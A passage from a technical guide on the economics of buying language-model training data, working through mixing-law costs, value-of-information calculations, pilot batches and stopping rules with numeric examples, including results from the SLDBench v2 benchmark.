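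Fitting a full mixing law takes more runs than most buyers can afford. Shukor and colleagues needed about 10 mixtures for four sources and about 20 for six or eight. The law also assumes an unlimited supply of each source, so it does not account for repeated data. With two sources, the developer can instead do one run with both and compare its gain with the sum of the separate gains. This comparison uses four runs, so its standard deviation is 2σ, or 0.016 for σ = 0.008. It can detect a large conflict between the sources but not a mild overlap.

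### When to stop, buy a pilot batch or run another experiment

Another experiment is worth its cost only if it could change the purchase. Suppose the developer is choosing between 20 billion tokens of A and 20 billion of B, and B's three possible exponents are equally likely. Without more information, the developer would buy B. An experiment that settled the exponent would change that decision only if the exponent turned out to be 0.35, in which case switching to A would save 0.11 points. Because the chance of that is one in three, the average saving is about 0.04 points. At $50,000 a point, the experiment is worth about $1,800, much less than the $8,000 cost of a series of annealing runs, so the developer should buy B without running it.

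Even if an experiment is worth running, a cheap one may not provide enough information. *SLDBench v2* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents buy experimental results to find a scaling law, also compared simple buying rules. With a budget of 2% of the full cost, buying the cheapest results in each group gave a median R² of −1.46. Buying results across a range of prices raised it to about zero, still no better than predicting the average. Most of the information came from the larger, more expensive runs.

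A pilot batch is better than another short run when the main risk is that a source will level off beyond the amounts tested. Suppose the developer plans to buy 100 billion tokens of B, and there is a one-in-five chance that B's gain levels off at 1.5 points. A pilot of 10 billion tokens wouldn't show whether it does, because B would gain about 1.5 points either way. At 20 billion, B would gain 2.0 points if it kept improving, and a large enough test could distinguish that from 1.5. If B had levelled off, the developer could spend the rest of the money on 80 billion tokens of A and gain at least 2.4 points.

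This pilot saves 0.18 points on average. The data costs nothing extra if the developer would have bought it anyway, but the training run and its baseline cost about $22,000 at a 10% share, so the pilot is worthwhile if a point is worth more than about $120,000. At a 30% share, the training would cost a third as much and the threshold would fall to about $41,000.

After each batch, the developer should refit the curve and stop if the next batch would cost more than its expected gain is worth. After 63 billion tokens of B, another 20 billion would cost $20,000 and add about 0.37 points, worth $18,000. If the exponent were 0.45, the gain would be worth $26,000, so a developer who still considers that exponent likely could reasonably buy one more batch. When the model has to reach a fixed target, the developer should also stop if even the most favourable curve that fits the runs levels off below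 the target.
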